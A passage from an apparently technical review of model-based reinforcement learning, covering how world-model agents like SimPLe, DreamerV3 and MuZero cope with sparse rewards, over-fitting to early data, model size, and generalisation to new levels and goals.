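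Khan and Šiljak traced the failure to the predictors having learned to ignore the block's earlier motion. On the normal floor, the block moves only while the robot pushes it, so the current image and action are almost enough to predict the next image. When the team removed the earlier motion from the input images, the error hardly changed, even on the slippery floor, where that motion was the missing information. The original, fully trained DINO-WM behaved in the same way. A larger or more varied ensemble probably wouldn't help, since every member would still lack this information.

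These results concern a world that has changed, but a policy can exploit a model even when the world stays the same. Another of Khan and Šiljak's measurements, taken with the physics unchanged, applies to both cases. Disagreement was a fairly good guide to which predictions would be wrong one step ahead, with a rank correlation of 0.56, but by the fifteenth imagined step the correlation had fallen to 0.22. Disagreement kept growing, unlike in Berger and colleagues' models, but it was now a poor guide to which rollouts to distrust. Khan and Šiljak used only one task and three predictors trained much less than the original, so the exact figures may not hold for other systems.

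The difference between the predicted and the actual next image was a better signal. It doubled on the slippery floor and rose fivefold after the shove. A robot can use this error to detect that its model no longer fits, but only after acting, so the error can't protect a policy that is still training inside the model.

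## What goes wrong when rewards are sparse?

A reward is sparse if it is zero on almost every step and arrives only after a long series of right actions. Sparse rewards are hard for any reinforcement learner, because most of its experience carries no information about the goal. They are even harder for an agent that trains in imagination, because its policy learns almost entirely from predicted rewards. The world model has to learn to predict the reward before the policy can learn to obtain it.

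Learning from sparse rewards can fail in three ways. The agent may never reach the reward, so its data contain no examples of it. It may reach the reward so rarely that the reward head, the part of the world model that predicts rewards, learns to predict zero everywhere. Or the reward head may predict rewards that don't exist, and the policy learns to pursue them.

Suppose 2,000 recorded steps contain a single reward. A reward head that always predicts zero is 99.95 per cent accurate, but a policy trained on its predictions has nothing to learn from. Another reward head correctly predicts the true reward but also predicts a reward on 1 per cent of the other steps. It is still 99 per cent accurate, but it produces 20 false rewards for each true one.

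### The road in Freeway

In Freeway, the player scores a point each time the chicken crosses the road. Cars keep knocking it back, so a player who moves at random almost never gets it across. Kaiser and colleagues report a score of 0.0 for random play and 30 for an average human.

SimPLe needs some of these rare crossings in its data. In the successful runs, the world model learned from them that crossing earns a reward, and the policy then trained in the model until it crossed reliably. The SimPLe paper lists Freeway and Pong as the two games in which SimPLe reached the maximum score.

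Other runs failed, and the team suspects that the policy stopped varying its actions too early. The agent then collected data only from the near lanes, so the model learned nothing useful about the far ones. In such a model, the chicken may disappear when it moves too high, so the agent cannot practise the rest of the crossing. In one run, the final policy repeatedly moved the chicken up to the second lane and left it there until a car hit it.

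The table gives Freeway scores over five runs of several versions of SimPLe.

| Version | Mean | Standard deviation | Median | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic model | 5.9 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 29.3 |
| Model with discrete bits | 20.3 | 18.5 | 33.5 | 34.0 |
| The same, with 25-step rollouts | 27.3 | 5.8 | 29.9 | 33.5 |
| The same, with longer model training (main results) | 16.7 | 15.7 | 21.5 | 32.0 |

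The paper doesn't list the individual scores, but most of them can be calculated. In the second row, the five scores add up to 101.5. The best three account for at least 101 of that, so the other two runs scored zero or close to it. No run scored near the average of 20.3, and the best score of 34.0 doesn't show that two of the five runs failed. The figures in the last row also fit only if two runs ended near zero. With the deterministic model, four of the five did.

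With 25-step rollouts, every run must have scored at least 9 or so. Shorter rollouts could have a real advantage, but with five runs it could also be luck. Luck can matter a lot, as in Private Eye, where the 25-step version averaged 1,334 points and the main version averaged 35. The 25-step version's median was only 100, because only two of its five runs had found something valuable.

Rainbow, which has no world model, scored 0.1 in Freeway after the same amount of play, so the world model isn't the cause of the difficulty. After ten times as much play, Rainbow averaged 13.0 with a standard deviation of 15.9, which suggests that some of its runs also failed completely.

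### Wrong only where the agent never goes

Mete, Sheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic World Models*, relate this kind of failure to a problem that control theorists described in the 1970s. An agent fits a model to its data, adopts the best policy for that model, and collects more data with that policy. Even if it does so forever, the model is only sure to become correct for the actions the policy actually takes:

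p(s′ | s, π(s)) = p\*(s′ | s, π(s))

Here p is the learned model, p\* is the real environment, and π(s) is the action the policy chooses in state s. The model can stay wrong about all other actions. In the Freeway run, the model could correctly predict that a chicken waiting in the second lane gets hit, and wrongly predict that the chicken vanishes higher up. The policy never took the chicken there, so no data corrected the error. Sutton's program missed the shortcut in its maze for the same reason.

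A remedy from 1982 is to bias the model towards reward. After t steps, the agent picks the model that maximises

α(t) · max J(p, π) + (1/t) · Σ ln p(s′ | s, a)

The first term is the return that the best policy would earn if the model were true, and the second measures how well the model fits the recorded data. Among models that fit the data about equally well, the agent therefore chooses the one with the highest predicted return and acts on it. If the predicted reward isn't there, the new data correct the model. The weight α(t) has to shrink to zero so that fit to the data eventually determines the choice of model, but more slowly than 1/t so that the agent stays optimistic long enough to test its predictions.

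Mete and colleagues approximate this in DreamerV3 by adding a loss that applies the actor's Reinforce rule to the model's predicted transitions. This makes transitions more likely when they lead to better returns than the critic predicted. On Atari 100k, the added loss raised the mean human-normalised score from 0.97 to 1.53, averaged over ten runs. Hafner and colleagues published a score of 1.25 for DreamerV3, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks, though 1.53 is still higher.

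In longer tests of 40 million samples, the optimistic agent earned nearly twice DreamerV3's return in Private Eye. In Montezuma's Revenge, another game that is hard to explore, it only matched DreamerV3's score. One likely limit is that the loss can only favour transitions in rollouts where the reward head or critic already predicts some difference in return, so it can't favour any if both predict zero everywhere.

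This approach is the opposite of the uncertainty penalties that protect agents trained on fixed recordings. Optimism about uncertain outcomes makes sense only if the agent can test its predictions in the real environment.

### Exploring where the model is unsure

An agent can also look for new situations without any hint of where the reward is by giving itself an intrinsic reward. This is a bonus it calculates from its own experience, such as Sutton's bonus for actions not tried for a long time. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) introduced Plan2Explore, an agent that bases such a bonus on Dreamer's world model.

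Five small networks take the model's current state and an action, and each predicts the encoder's description of the next image. The networks disagree about unfamiliar situations and come to agree once they have trained on them. The intrinsic reward is the variance of their predictions:

D(s, a) = Σₖ (μₖ − μ̄)² / (K − 1)

where μₖ is the prediction of network k, μ̄ is the average prediction, and K is 5. The exploration policy trains in imagination to collect this bonus instead of the task's reward.

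Older curiosity methods reward an agent for prediction error, which it can measure only after it reaches a place, which is by then less new. Plan2Explore instead rewards disagreement among the predictions of five networks, which it can estimate in advance, so the agent can plan a route to situations it expects to be new. An agent rewarded for prediction error could also keep tossing a coin forever, because it can never predict the result. In Plan2Explore, the five networks all settle on the same average prediction, so the bonus disappears.

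After exploration, the team gave the agent a reward function. The agent used it to label the recorded steps, trained a reward head on the labels, and then trained a policy in imagination, without further interaction with the simulator. The table gives scores out of 1,000 after 3.5 million simulator steps. The last column is for a Dreamer agent that received the task's rewards throughout.

| Task | Plan2Explore | Curiosity | Random play | Dreamer with rewards |
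|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole, sparse reward | 603 | 325 | 95 | 790 |
| Pendulum swing-up | 793 | 57 | 17 | 829 |
| Hopping on one leg | 433 | 390 | 12 | 337 |
| Walking on four legs | 183 | 368 | 130 | 921 |
| Average of 20 tasks | 564 | 489 | 342 | 695 |

On the sparse cart-and-pole task, exploring by disagreement scored more than six times as high as using random data. In hopping it beat the agent that had access to the rewards, presumably because that agent had learned a worse way to hop. It did badly at walking on four legs. A four-legged robot can do many novel things unrelated to walking, and an agent that explores without a goal has no reason to prefer the useful ones. But the data it collects can serve several goals. A Dreamer agent rewarded only for making a simulated cheetah run forward produced a model that was useless for running backward or flipping, while Plan2Explore's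 model worked for all three.

The procedure also assumes that someone can supply a reward function for old recordings. This is easy in a simulator, but in a game where the reward is hidden until the player earns it, the agent would still have to reach the reward during exploration.

### Putting the reward in by hand

A much simpler remedy is to add demonstrations to the data. *Masked Generative Priors Improve World Models Sequence Modelling Capabilities* (2024) reports that *STORM*, the transformer agent of Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), needed demonstrations to score in Freeway, and that IRIS needed a change in how randomly it chose actions.

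A demonstration gives the reward head an example of a crossing that earns a reward. Imagined rollouts start from recorded situations, so the demonstration also lets some of them start with the chicken already in the far lanes, where a few lucky moves are enough to finish. The policy can then learn the last part of the crossing first and the earlier parts later.

The GIT-STORM paper reports that DreamerV3 and STORM both score 0 on Freeway without a demonstration. GIT-STORM, which has a better sequence predictor, scored 13, so improving the model can help a little. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* lists STORM's published Freeway score as 34.0, but its own reproduction of STORM scored 0.2. A missing demonstration may explain the gap. Scores obtained with and without a demonstration are not comparable, even if they appear in the same column of a benchmark table.

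### Why a reward head settles on zero

A world model can fail to predict sparse rewards even when they are in its training data. *DreamSmooth* (Lee, Abbeel and Lee, 2023) compared DreamerV3's predicted rewards with the true ones in Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft, and found that the model missed most of the rewards the agent had earned.

One explanation for missed rewards is that their exact timing is hard to predict. Suppose the reward is 1 on the step when a block first touches a bin, and the camera angle hides the exact moment of contact. Predicting zero throughout gives a total squared error of 1. Predicting the reward one step late gives an error of 2, because the reward head misses the real reward and predicts one where there is none. Unless the reward head can predict the exact step, its error is lower if it always predicts zero.

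If the reward model knew that a reward of 1 would fall on one of ten steps, it could in principle predict 0.1 on each. Compared with predicting zero on every step, this lowers the total squared error only from 1 to 0.9, which is a weak incentive to learn anything. It raises the total absolute error from 1 to 1.8, so under that loss zero is the best prediction. This agrees with the team's tests on a simulated robot desk, where absolute error did much worse than the other losses. DreamerV3's two-hot regression didn't solve the problem either.

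Missed rewards visibly affected the agents' behaviour. On the robot desk, the agent had to push a block into a bin, push another off the table and press a button, in that order. The reward head didn't reliably detect when the second task was complete, and the policy got stuck after the first. In an earth-moving simulation, the reward head missed the reward for dumping rocks into a truck, and the policy often dropped them beside it.

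DreamSmooth changes the recorded rewards rather than the network. When an episode ends, the program replaces each reward with a weighted average of the rewards around it:

r̃ₜ = Σᵢ fᵢ · rₜ₊ᵢ, where the weights fᵢ add up to 1

Each finished task on the robot desk earns 300 points. Smoothing with bell-curve weights that have a standard deviation of 3 steps spreads this reward over nearby steps, leaving about 40 points on the step itself, 24 three steps away and 5 six steps away. The total is unchanged, but bad timing is penalised far less. The penalty for a prediction that is one step late falls from twice the penalty for predicting zero to about 5 per cent of it. A prediction that is four steps out is still penalised less than predicting zero.

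Smoothing needs one extra line of code. It improved reward prediction for 15 of the 19 Crafter achievements that the agents reached. It also clearly improved final performance and learning speed on three other tasks: the robot desk, the earth-moving task and turning a block with a robot hand. These results come from three runs per method. Those three tasks also have frequent small rewards that guide the agent towards the large ones, so they test whether the agent can predict a rare reward more than whether it can find one.

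Lee and colleagues tested two other explanations. A larger reward head made almost no difference. Drawing half of the training sequences from those that contained a rare reward helped, but the agent still learned more slowly than with smoothing. This method also requires someone to specify which rewards to favour. Rarity is therefore part of the problem, but timing seems to matter more.

### One number against 12,288

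The reward head also competes with the decoder, which reconstructs 12,288 values per image, while the reward head predicts only one. *HarmonyDream* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2023) measured the two losses in DreamerV2 and found the reward loss was about a hundredth of the image loss. Training can then reduce the total loss by improving the image reconstruction, even if reward prediction stays poor.

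Simply multiplying the reward loss by 10 or 100 made agents learn much faster on three robot tasks. Dropping the image loss altogether gave poor and erratic results. HarmonyDream sets the balance automatically by minimising

L/σ + ln(1 + σ)

for each loss L, where σ is a learned number. At the best σ, a loss of 100 contributes 0.99 to the total and a loss of 1 contributes 0.62. A ratio of 100 to 1 becomes 1.6 to 1. The "1 +" in the formula prevents a very small loss from getting an enormous weight.

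With this change, DreamerV2 succeeded in over 75 per cent of attempts at a simulated pushing task and over 90 per cent at an assembly task, where the original agent learned nothing useful. Gains across the robot tasks ranged from 10 to 69 percentage points. The method also raised DreamerV3's mean score on Atari 100k to 1.365.

This is only indirect evidence about sparse rewards. For one of the two robot benchmarks, Ma and colleagues chose tasks with frequent rewards because most of the others have sparse rewards and need expert demonstrations. In Crafter, where rewards are sparse but the images are simple, they found only marginal gains. Rebalancing helps when visual detail drowns out the reward, but it does little when rewards are rare.

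### Rewards that aren't there

Ma and colleagues also saw a reward head err in the other direction. They trained DreamerV2 on a fixed set of recordings of a robot whose task was to pull up a lever. In one episode the robot failed to lift it, but the world model had learned that the lever moves when the arm does, so it predicted a rising lever and the wrong rewards. When the reward loss was weighted 100 times more heavily, the model correctly predicted that the lever stayed down.

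False rewards do more harm in sparse tasks because there is little true reward to outweigh them. Suppose the only real reward is 1 and lies 100 steps away, and the reward head wrongly predicts 0.01 for every step the agent stands in a certain corner. With DreamerV3's discount factor of 0.997, the real reward is worth 0.74 now, and standing in the corner forever is worth 0.01 / 0.003, or about 3.3. Training on imagined trajectories will therefore favour the corner. The same error would hardly matter in a task that gave a reward of 1 on most steps.

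As with other errors that a policy exploits, further real play can correct this one, but a fixed set of recordings can't.

Training a model to miss fewer real rewards can also make it predict more false ones. In Crafter, smoothing rewards with either a bell curve or a plain average over neighbouring steps improved reward prediction, but agents trained this way did worse than ordinary DreamerV3. Lee and colleagues suspected that the cause was smoothing in both directions, which requires the reward head to predict part of a reward before the agent has earned it. For example, an agent standing beside a diamond may seem about to mine it but then walk away.

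To test this, they spread each reward in one direction only. Agents did best when the reward was spread over the steps after the agent earned it, worse when it was spread both ways, and worst when it was spread over the steps before. The reward heads that had to anticipate rewards also predicted many more false ones. Lee and colleagues prove that when rewards are spread only over later steps, the best policy for the smoothed rewards is also best for the original rewards, provided the agent can take past states into account.

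### Diamonds in Minecraft

DreamerV3's success in Minecraft is the strongest evidence that imagination training can cope with sparse rewards. Each episode takes place in a new, randomly generated world and lasts until the player dies or 36,000 steps (30 minutes of play) have passed. The agent has to obtain 12 items in sequence, from a log through wooden, stone and iron pickaxes to a diamond, and earns a reward of 1 the first time it gets each item in an episode. Even a perfect full-length episode would average only one reward per 3,000 steps. Experienced human players need about 20 minutes to get a diamond.

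*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* reports that every DreamerV3 agent found a diamond within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of play. None of the comparison agents found one, though several got as far as the iron pickaxe. DreamerV3 used no human recordings and ran with its default settings for nine days on one graphics processor. VPT had also found diamonds, but it used human recordings and 720 processors for nine days.

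DreamerV3 could find a diamond, but not in every episode. Its average return was 9.1, so a typical episode ended about three items short.

The reward scheme probably helped a great deal. The agent is rewarded for each item, and each item is needed for the next, so it never has to discover the whole sequence at once. Once it can reliably make a stone pickaxe, for example, it only has to come across iron ore. Freeway has no intermediate rewards, so a chicken that makes it nine-tenths of the way across gets no more reward than one that never moves.

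The team also made blocks easier to break, as earlier researchers had done. Normally a player has to hold a key down, which is difficult for a policy that picks its actions at random from a distribution. If it presses the key with 90 per cent probability at each step, it will hold the key for 30 steps in a row only about 4 per cent of the time.

Several features of the algorithm also suit the task, including image reconstruction, the critic's estimate of rewards beyond the rollout, and the limit on return normalisation. Because rollouts start from recorded situations, an agent that has made an iron pickaxe once can practise from that point many times. The published tests don't show which feature mattered most for collecting diamonds.

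DreamerV3 has no bonus for novelty and explores only through the variety in its policy's actions. It scored 0 in Freeway on Atari 100k, but it finds diamonds in Minecraft, where it had 1,000 times as much real experience and received intermediate rewards.

Later agents need less experience on tasks of this kind. Craftax-classic, a two-dimensional survival game closely related to Crafter, also rewards a series of achievements. *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL* describes an agent that earned 67.4 per cent of the possible reward there after a million steps, compared with 53.2 per cent for DreamerV3 and 65.0 per cent for human players.

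## How do models over-fit their data, and agents their environment?

An agent's early experience is a poor basis for a world model, even when rewards are frequent, because it is brief and covers few situations. SimPLe, for example, trains its model for the first 45,000 updates on about seven minutes of random play, which in Pong includes hardly any rallies.

The model first learns things that hold in general, such as how fast the ball moves. After that, it can reduce its training error only by memorising details of the recorded points. Its error on recordings held out of training typically falls for a while and then rises.

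This kind of over-fitting can occur without a policy, and a developer can detect it by comparing the error on training recordings with the error on held-out recordings from the same play. Model exploitation can occur even when those two errors are equal, because the policy steers towards situations that appear in neither set. The two problems are connected, though, because a model that fits its data badly has more errors for a policy to exploit.

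### How many updates per real step?

In ordinary machine learning, a developer stops training when the held-out error starts to rise. A model-based agent can't stop training permanently, because new data keep arriving. Developers fix the number of updates per step in the real environment in advance, and finding a good number takes many complete training runs.

Dorka, Welschehold and Burgard (2023), in *Dynamic Update-to-Data Ratio*, adjust the ratio of model updates to environment steps during training. Their program sets aside a small part of the agent's experience and measures the model's image error on it every 500 steps. If the error has fallen since the last check, the program treats the model as still under-fitting and shortens the interval between updates by a factor of 1.3. If the error has risen, the program lengthens the interval by the same factor. Five improvements in a row would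 take the model from one update every 16 steps to about one every 4.

With this rule, DreamerV2's interquartile mean on Atari 100k rose by roughly 300 per cent. Most of the gain seems to come from reducing under-fitting, since the rule averaged one update every 3.9 steps, while DreamerV2's default for Atari is one every 16. When Dorka and colleagues tried fixed intervals, scores improved as the interval shrank from 16 steps to 2, then got worse at 1. The rule did about as well as the best fixed intervals, without a search to find them. In much longer runs on five games, it averaged one update every 13.5 steps, close to the default, and still scored higher than the default did.

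On simulated control tasks, the rule led to slightly fewer updates than the default and the agent performed better overall, so the timing of updates matters as well as their number. The rule also made the agent less sensitive to a badly chosen learning rate. But because the rule monitors the image error, it could miss over-fitting that affects only a small object or the reward.

### When early data leave a lasting mark

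In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) found that agents tend to over-fit to early interactions and ignore useful evidence from later ones, which they called primacy bias. To counter it, they periodically reset part of the agent's network, which then relearns from a replay buffer that has come to hold more varied experience. Resets consistently improved their agents on Atari 100k and on control tasks, and BBF also uses them.

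Qiao, Lyu and Li (2023), in *Mind the Model, Not the Agent*, tried the same remedy on the model-based method of Janner and colleagues, using the one-legged robot Hopper. Resetting the policy and value networks made the results worse. They then varied the number of updates for the policy and the world model separately. More policy updates helped up to about 80 per real step, whereas a model-free agent already did worse at 20. The world model was far more sensitive to extra updates. Training it five times as often as the default of once every 250 steps clearly lowered the agent's score.

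The likely reason is that the policy and the model learn from different data. The policy trains on plentiful, constantly changing imagined experience, and the model's errors add some variation to it. The model trains only on the real recordings, which are few at first.

Qiao and colleagues therefore reset the world model instead. In DreamerV2, they reset only the network that predicts the next latent state, replacing its weights every 200,000 steps with a mixture of 20 per cent old values and 80 per cent random ones. The table gives the interquartile mean over 20 control tasks.

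| World-model updates | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| One every 5 steps (default) | 687 | 633 |
| One per step | 617 | 700 |
| Two per step | 534 | 673 |

Resets help when the model trains a lot and hurt when it doesn't, presumably because a lightly trained model has little to unlearn. They also help less if the developer can tune the update rate. With the best rate for each version, apparently chosen separately for each task, the scores were 783 with resets and 762 without, with overlapping confidence intervals.

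Another experiment suggests that the later data were good enough to learn from, but that a model already trained heavily on random play learned poorly from them. The team used the mediocre policy from a Hopper run with too many model updates to collect the starting data for a new run. With the same high update rate, the new run learned faster, scored higher and had a more accurate model.

How many updates are too many depends on the design. DreamerV3 improved when it replayed its data more often, even at rates far above DreamerV2's defaults.

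### When a larger model predicts worse

Over-fitting also depends on the size of the model. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (Kim, 2026) tested this on the 26 games of Atari 100k, with a fixed set of 100,000 recorded transitions per game. One image encoder compresses the frames of all the games into codes of 512 numbers. A transformer predicts the next code and the reward from up to 144 earlier steps. Kim trained separate transformers for each game, with 2 to 96 layers (about 6 million to 300 million parameters), and measured their errors on held-out recordings.

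| Effect of a larger model | Games |
|---|---|
| Better throughout | 12, including Assault, Asterix, Boxing and Hero |
| Worse beyond a moderate size | Alien, Amidar, Breakout, Gopher, Kangaroo, Ms. Pac-Man |
| Worse, then better again | Pong, Qbert |
| Little change, since a small model is enough | Bank Heist, Battle Zone, Freeway, Frostbite, Kung Fu Master, Seaquest |

In Amidar, a maze game, models with 8 to 12 layers predicted best, and the 96-layer model did worse than the 8-layer one. In Pong, prediction error fell up to 8 layers, rose between 12 and 48, and reached its lowest point at 96.

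Kim explains these patterns with the interpolation threshold, the size at which a model becomes just large enough to fit its training data perfectly. Suppose someone fits a curve to ten noisy points. A straight line misses most of them. A polynomial with ten coefficients can pass through all ten, but only one does, and it may swing wildly between the points. With many more coefficients, infinitely many curves pass through every point, and training tends to find one of the smoother ones. The error on new points can therefore rise as the model approaches the threshold and fall again beyond it, a pattern called double descent.

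On this account, Pong's models cross the threshold within the range of sizes Kim tested, Assault's are past it from the start, and Amidar's never reach it. The explanation fits Pong well but Amidar less well, because Amidar's training error was already close to zero with 4 layers, which would normally mean the model had passed the threshold. Kim shows convincingly that the larger Amidar models over-fit, because their training error stayed near zero while their held-out error rose. It is less clear why they didn't recover at 96 layers.

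Kim also suggests that the games differ because of how hard the next frame is to predict, not how hard the game is to play. Alien, Amidar and Ms. Pac-Man have mazes and several enemies that move independently, and in Breakout a tiny error in the ball's angle soon puts it in the wrong place. In Freeway, the cars move sideways at constant speed. This explanation is plausible for those games, but it is an interpretation after the fact. Bank Heist also has a maze and pursuers, yet a small model was enough for it.

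### One model for 26 games

Kim then trained transformers of up to 1.2 billion parameters, each on the recordings of all 26 games. Once these joint models were large enough to fit the data, larger ones predicted every game at least as well, including Amidar and Alien. However, a model trained on only one game predicted that game better than a joint model of the same size, because the joint model has to use the same parameters for all 26.

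The steady improvement doesn't by itself show that variety prevents over-fitting, because the joint models also had 26 times as much data. The largest had about 460 parameters per recorded transition, the same ratio as a single-game model with about 15 layers. The models trained only on Amidar started to get clearly worse only between 12 and 24 layers. The joint models may therefore have been too small, relative to their data, to show the same decline.

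Kim tested this in a smaller experiment, keeping the total at 100,000 transitions but replacing half of the Amidar recordings with recordings of Assault. The error on Amidar kept falling up to 48 layers and rose only at 96. Recordings of Gopher, another game in which large models over-fit, delayed the rise much less. Variety therefore seems to help even when the amount of data is fixed, though the evidence covers only two pairs of games. The evidence also concerns only the model size at which over-fitting begins, so a joint model may over-fit less and still predict Amidar worse than a single-game model of the right size.

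### What the 0.770 measures

To test whether such models are good enough to learn from, Kim trained PPO policies entirely inside them and then ran the policies in the real games. The median score over the 26 games was 0.770 and the mean was 0.749, where 0 is random play and 1 is the expert that supplied the recordings. The policies beat the expert in Amidar, Gopher and Seaquest. These results come from the best single-game model for each game, and Kim did not train the policies in the joint model.

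Better predictions generally led to better policies. In Amidar and Qbert, policies trained in a 12-layer model clearly beat those trained in a larger model that had predicted worse. In Demon Attack, where larger models predict better, policies trained in a 48-layer model beat those trained in a 24-layer one. In Kung Fu Master, model size made no difference to the predictions or the policies. A separate network predicted the rewards, and it was the same for every model size. Kim chose the version that gave the fewest false rewards, because a policy can exploit them. Policies tended to do better in games where this network was more accurate, although the correlation was moderate (0.41).

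The result depends heavily on the source of the recordings. The expert for each game was a PPO agent that had trained for up to about 100 million real steps, a thousand times the length of the recordings. In games such as Hero and Frostbite, the recordings include late stages that an agent starting from scratch would have to reach first. The score of 0.770 shows that 100,000 well-chosen transitions can be enough to recover most of an expert's skill, but an agent might still need more than 100,000 steps of its own to acquire that skill. The score also isn't comparable with the human-normalised scores on Atari 100k.

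The recordings are not pure expert play either. At step i of the recording, the agent took a random action with probability

p = 1 − log₁₀(1 + i) / 5

This gives 60 per cent after 100 steps, 20 per cent after 10,000 and almost zero at the end. Over the whole recording, only about 9 per cent of the actions were random. These random actions matter because a model that learns only from an expert, like LOMPO's model on the door task, gets little data on what follows a mistake.

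Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, provide evidence that expert data alone are a poor choice for training. They trained DreamerV3 agents on 31 tasks, then trained new agents only on recordings of the originals. The new agents usually did worse than the originals. They did worse still when trained only on the second half of the recordings, made after the original agent had become competent.

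A new agent may do worse than the original even when it learns from a complete record of the original's training. In one version of the experiment, the new agent received the same training examples in the same order and differed only in its random starting weights, but it still performed worse. Those weights led it to a slightly different policy, which took it to places the original had rarely visited, and it had no real practice there to correct its errors. In a simple maze, places on the original's final route appeared a median of 650 times in its recordings, compared with 37 for places on the new agent's route. In some tasks, the new agent performed worse even with an identical world model, so the model's predictions aren't the only cause.

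### A high score in an unchanging game

An agent can also over-fit its environment, even if its model is accurate. An Atari game is nearly the same every time, so a high score doesn't show whether the agent has learned the game or a trick that works only in this version of it.

Pong has such a trick, because the built-in opponent moves up when the ball is above its paddle and down when the ball is below, so its position shows roughly how high the ball is. Trained agents use the opponent's paddle to decide where to move their own. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, therefore made a version where the opponent stands still while the ball travels towards the agent. This makes the game no harder for a person. The researchers made more than 200 such variations of Atari games, most of them simplifications. In one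 version of Freeway, for example, the cars don't move.

About 130 people each practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and a variation. They did better on the variation in 13 games, slightly worse in Bank Heist and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze had changed. The deep networks had trained for 200 million frames per game, and their scores fell sharply on most variations. IMPALA, the most robust of them, lost more than half of its score in 10 of the 15 games. Agents that received a list of objects instead of pixels handled colour changes well but still failed on most gameplay changes.

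All the deep agents in this test were model-free. Training in a world model would probably not have prevented the failure in Pong, because an accurate model would also reproduce the opponent's habit of following the ball.

### New levels and new backgrounds

Procgen is a set of 16 games similar to Atari games. A program generates their levels with different layouts and backgrounds, so developers can train an agent on some levels and test it on others. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker and colleagues, 2021) uses Procgen to compare MuZero with a Q-learning agent that had the same network but no model. Each agent trained for 30 million frames on 500 levels per game. The table gives average scores on new levels, where 0 is the lowest possible score and 1 the highest.

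| Agent | Score on new levels |
|---|---|
| Q-learning, without a model | 0.36 |
| Q-learning that also learns a model but doesn't plan with it | 0.45 |
| MuZero | 0.50 |
| MuZero, also reconstructing pixels | 0.57 |
| MuZero, also picking out the true future frame from others | 0.63 |
| MuZero, also predicting its own future codes | 0.64 |

Learning to predict accounted for more than half of MuZero's advantage over plain Q-learning, even when the agent never planned with the predictions, and planning accounted for the rest. The best results came from objectives that predict codes rather than pixels, so the network can discard irrelevant detail. But plain MuZero, which predicts only rewards, values and policies, lost too much detail. In Chaser, a maze game, its predicted states lost track of the player's exact position within five steps, and adding pixel reconstruction fixed this.

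These extra objectives helped only when the training levels were varied enough. They made almost no difference with 10 levels but raised scores substantially with 100 or more. A researcher who tested them on a single fixed game might wrongly conclude that they were useless.

Procgen changes the background and the layout together, so its scores don't show how much either matters alone. The driving-video tests, in which the decoder-free MuDreamer did far better than DreamerV3, isolate the background more. But those agents trained with the videos in the background, so the tests measure how well an agent learns despite distraction, not whether an agent trained against a plain background would cope with a new one.

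### New goals

A new goal is a harder test, because the agent's experience may contain little information about what will earn a reward. Anand and colleagues also used Meta-World, in which a simulated robot arm does tasks such as picking up or pushing objects. They trained agents on 10 or 45 tasks, tested them on five new ones, and then let them practise those five for 10 million steps. The table gives success rates.

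| | MuZero | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| 10 training tasks | 97.6% | 85.2% |
| New tasks, without practice | 26.5% | 6.8% |
| New tasks, after practice | 94.1% | 80.1% |
| 45 training tasks | 77.2% | 55.9% |
| New tasks, without practice | 17.7% | 10.8% |
| New tasks, after practice | 76.7% | 78.1% |

On tasks with new rewards, MuZero did better than Q-learning before any practice, but both mostly failed. Pixel reconstruction, which had helped on new levels, made little difference. One possible reason is that MuZero's model learns what matters for the training rewards, and a new reward may depend on something else. The agent also has to find out what the new reward is, which it can't do from a model of how objects move.

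Walker, Vértes and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the role of model-based learning in exploration and transfer*, removed the bias towards the training rewards by giving the agents no task rewards at first. The agents explored in search of novelty instead. A fixed random network turned each image into a list of numbers, and a second network learned to predict that list. The agent received a bonus wherever the prediction was poor, usually because the place was unfamiliar. The agents then learned tasks with ordinary rewards. The study used MuZero and a matching Q-learning agent, and let each reuse what the other had learned.

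The benefit was clearest in Crafter, the simplified Minecraft, which generates a new world for each episode. The agents explored for 150 million steps and then had a million steps with rewards.

| Exploration, then learning with rewards | Crafter score (%) | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| With a model in both phases | 16.4 | 12.7 |
| With a model, then without | 8.8 | 5.0 |
| Without a model, then with | 6.2 | 9.3 |
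| Without a model in either phase | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| No exploration phase, with a model | 4.4 | 8.5 |

The agent needed a model in both phases to get the full benefit. Walker and colleagues reset parts of the agent between the phases and found that the learned dynamics and the exploration policy both contributed. The policy helps because MuZero's search uses it to decide which actions to examine, so transferring only the world model would discard useful knowledge. DreamerV3 scored 14.5 without an exploration phase, so the 150 million extra steps gave only a modest improvement over the best agent of the time.

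The benefit was smaller on two sets of robot tasks. In RoboDesk, the desk and objects were the same in both phases, and only the rewards were new. Exploring with a model made learning faster, particularly on tasks with several steps, but didn't improve the final success rate. In Meta-World, the new tasks involved unfamiliar objects. The model gave a small advantage for the first 20 million of about 85 million frames and none later, while agents that explored without a model did worse than those that started from scratch. The robot could reuse what it had learned about its arm, but this was apparently not enough. A learned model therefore helps much more with a new goal in a familiar kind of world than in a world that behaves differently.

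### Collecting more varied experience

Varied data has the broadest support among the remedies for both kinds of over-fitting. It delayed over-fitting in Kim's models and made the extra objectives useful on Procgen. So far, joint training has been shown to reduce prediction error, but not to improve the play of policies trained inside the joint model. Objectives that train models to ignore irrelevant detail work well on new levels and moving backgrounds, but have helped little with new goals.

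When no more games or levels are available, an agent can still gather varied data by exploring. Chen and colleagues had one agent explore with Plan2Explore's disagreement bonus and trained new agents on its recordings. The new agents generally did better than the explorer's own task policy, and on some tasks they matched an agent that had practised the task itself. On hard tasks, such as making a four-legged robot run, pure exploration again did much worse than practising the task. Weighting novelty and the task's reward equally worked better there, though the best balance varied by task.

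A new agent also usually caught up with the original when it could add 10 per cent of its own experience to the recordings. Chen and colleagues reduced this share by letting the agent collect data only when it needed them. Every 5,000 steps, the program compared the world model's error on the agent's latest episodes with its error on the recordings. If the ratio was above 1.35, the agent was probably in unfamiliar situations and collected 2,000 more steps. This took an average of 5.7 per cent extra data over the 31 tasks and worked about as well as the fixed 10 per cent. The saving is smaller than these percentages suggest, because the agent also has to play four real episodes for every check.

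## Do strong agents contain accurate world models?

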